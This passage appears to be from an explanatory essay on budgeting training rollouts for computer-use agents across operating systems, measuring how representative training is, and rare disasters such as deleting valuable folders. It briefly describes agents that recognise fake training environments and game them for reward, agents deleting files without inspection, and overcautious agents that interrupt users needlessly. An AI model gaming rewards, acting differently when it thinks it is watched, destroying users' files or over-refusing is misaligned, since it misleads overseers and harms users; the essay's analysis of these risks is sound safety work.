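The answer depends on transfer, t, the value of a Linux rollout as preparation for Windows tasks, compared with that of a Windows rollout. If t = 0.10, ten Linux rollouts help with Windows as much as one Windows rollout does. To keep the algebra short, assume that practice on Windows doesn't help with Linux, and that each doubling of relevant practice adds the same amount of skill. With L Linux rollouts and W Windows rollouts, the developer then wants the largest value of

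0.7 × ln(W + tL) + 0.3 × ln(L), where L + 5W = 100,000

Let u be the share of users' tasks on Windows and c the cost ratio. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share of the budget to spend on Windows:

s = (u − ct) / (1 − ct)

If ct is as large as u or larger, the best share is zero.

| Transfer from Linux to Windows (t) | Budget share for Windows | Windows rollouts | Linux rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
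| 0 | 70% | 14,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 8,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.14 or more | 0% | 0 | 100,000 |

When no skill transfers from Linux to Windows, the best share of the budget to spend on Windows rollouts is 70% at any cost ratio. If the price rises, the developer just gets fewer rollouts for the same money. When some skill transfers, the best share depends on the price, because cheaper Linux practice also improves performance on Windows. At t = 0.10, cutting the cost ratio from 5 to 2 would raise the best Windows share from 40% to 62.5%.

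Nobody has a good estimate of t. In *OS-Helix*, the Ubuntu demonstrations helped about a tenth as much on Windows as on Ubuntu, which would roughly put t just below 0.10 and the Windows share at about 43%. The reinforcement learning that followed added 3.69 points on Ubuntu and 5.92 on Windows, a ratio of about 1.6, which would make any spending on Windows a waste. These ratios lead to opposite decisions, but neither really measures t, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

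UI-TARS-2 reports strong transfer between interfaces rather than operating systems. ByteDance trained one model to find information by clicking alone, and another to find it both by clicking alone and by clicking with extra tools. The second model had half as much practice with clicking alone but did better at it. In the budget example, t would be above 1.

Under the formula, practice can also only help. In reality, t can be negative if training reinforces a bad habit, for example if each Linux rollout strengthens the agent's preference for deleting folders without looking inside them. At t = −0.05, the best Windows share would rise to 76%, but buying more Windows rollouts would be a poor response unless their scores also counted lost files. The developer could instead put a user's files in ordinary Linux containers and penalise the agent for destroying them, which would cost far less than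 running thousands of desktops. Windows machines are worth their price for teaching things that only Windows has, such as PowerShell's syntax and the way Excel locks a workbook.

### Measuring how representative training is

The simplest measure compares how often each feature occurs in training and in use. If p is a feature's share of training rollouts and q its share of real sessions, the total variation distance is

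D = ½ × Σ |p − q|

Suppose a developer runs 90% of its training rollouts on Linux and 10% on Windows, while its users' sessions are 5% Linux, 70% Windows and 25% macOS. Then D is 0.85, so the developer would have to change the operating system in 85% of rollouts to match its users.

Matching features one at a time can still produce an unrealistic set of training environments. A developer could have the right share of Windows machines and the right share of unsaved documents, but put every unsaved document on Linux. Matching the frequency of each combination avoids this, but ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare to measure well. ByteDance was more selective in choosing tasks to record, weighting them by how often people do them, how much people benefit, and how widely the skills apply.

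Another option is to have a model judge whether a session is practice or real, as OpenAI did with its simulated coding sessions. The agent being trained may already be telling them apart. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor said that training environments should resemble users' computers as closely as possible because a model can sometimes recognise a fake one. The model may then try tricks to earn more reward. If the judge can't tell the sessions apart, that is a good sign, but the judge may have missed a clue that the agent would notice.

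Comparing an agent's behavior in training and in real use reveals more about its habits than comparing the computers it runs on. For example, a developer could measure how often the agent inspects a folder before deleting it, first in training and then in sessions with users who have agreed to be studied. If the rates differ, some feature of the environment is affecting the agent's behavior, even if nobody thought to list it. Matching rates wouldn't show that the agent is careful, since it may be careless in both settings.

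Even training environments that perfectly matched users' computers would not teach an agent to avoid rare disasters. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 leftover folders holds something worth 1,000 finished tasks. Deleting a folder without looking gains 0.04 of a task each time but loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should inspect it first. A representative set of 100,000 rollouts would contain only ten of these valuable folders. If scores run from 0 to 1, a disastrous deletion can at most turn a success into a 0, which lowers the average reward for deleting by 0.00008. Training would therefore still favour deletion by almost the full 0.04.

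To reverse that preference without changing the scores, the developer would have to put such a folder in more than 5% of rollouts, at least 500 times its real frequency. The developer could instead keep the folder at its real frequency and subtract more than 400 points for each disaster. But the agent would then learn from a few very large penalties, and some training runs might include hardly any.

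Overrepresenting disasters in training also makes an agent too cautious. An agent that treats every folder as precious will waste time inspecting temporary files, and one that learns to ask each time will annoy its users. Inspection is quick enough in this example to be worthwhile. When caution means interrupting somebody, the developer also needs to include ordinary cases in training so that the agent can learn to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

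Tests that average over users can also miss rare disasters. If a developer tried two versions of an agent in 50,000 sessions each, and the old one caused a disaster once in every 10,000 sessions, it would cause about five. A new version that was twice as dangerous would cause about ten. That difference could easily be chance, and if the new version had a better average score, it would look ready for release. Developers can find such cases sooner by collecting them from incidents like the July deletions, but they need to keep some quite different cases out of training to test whether the agent can handle situations unlike those it trained on.
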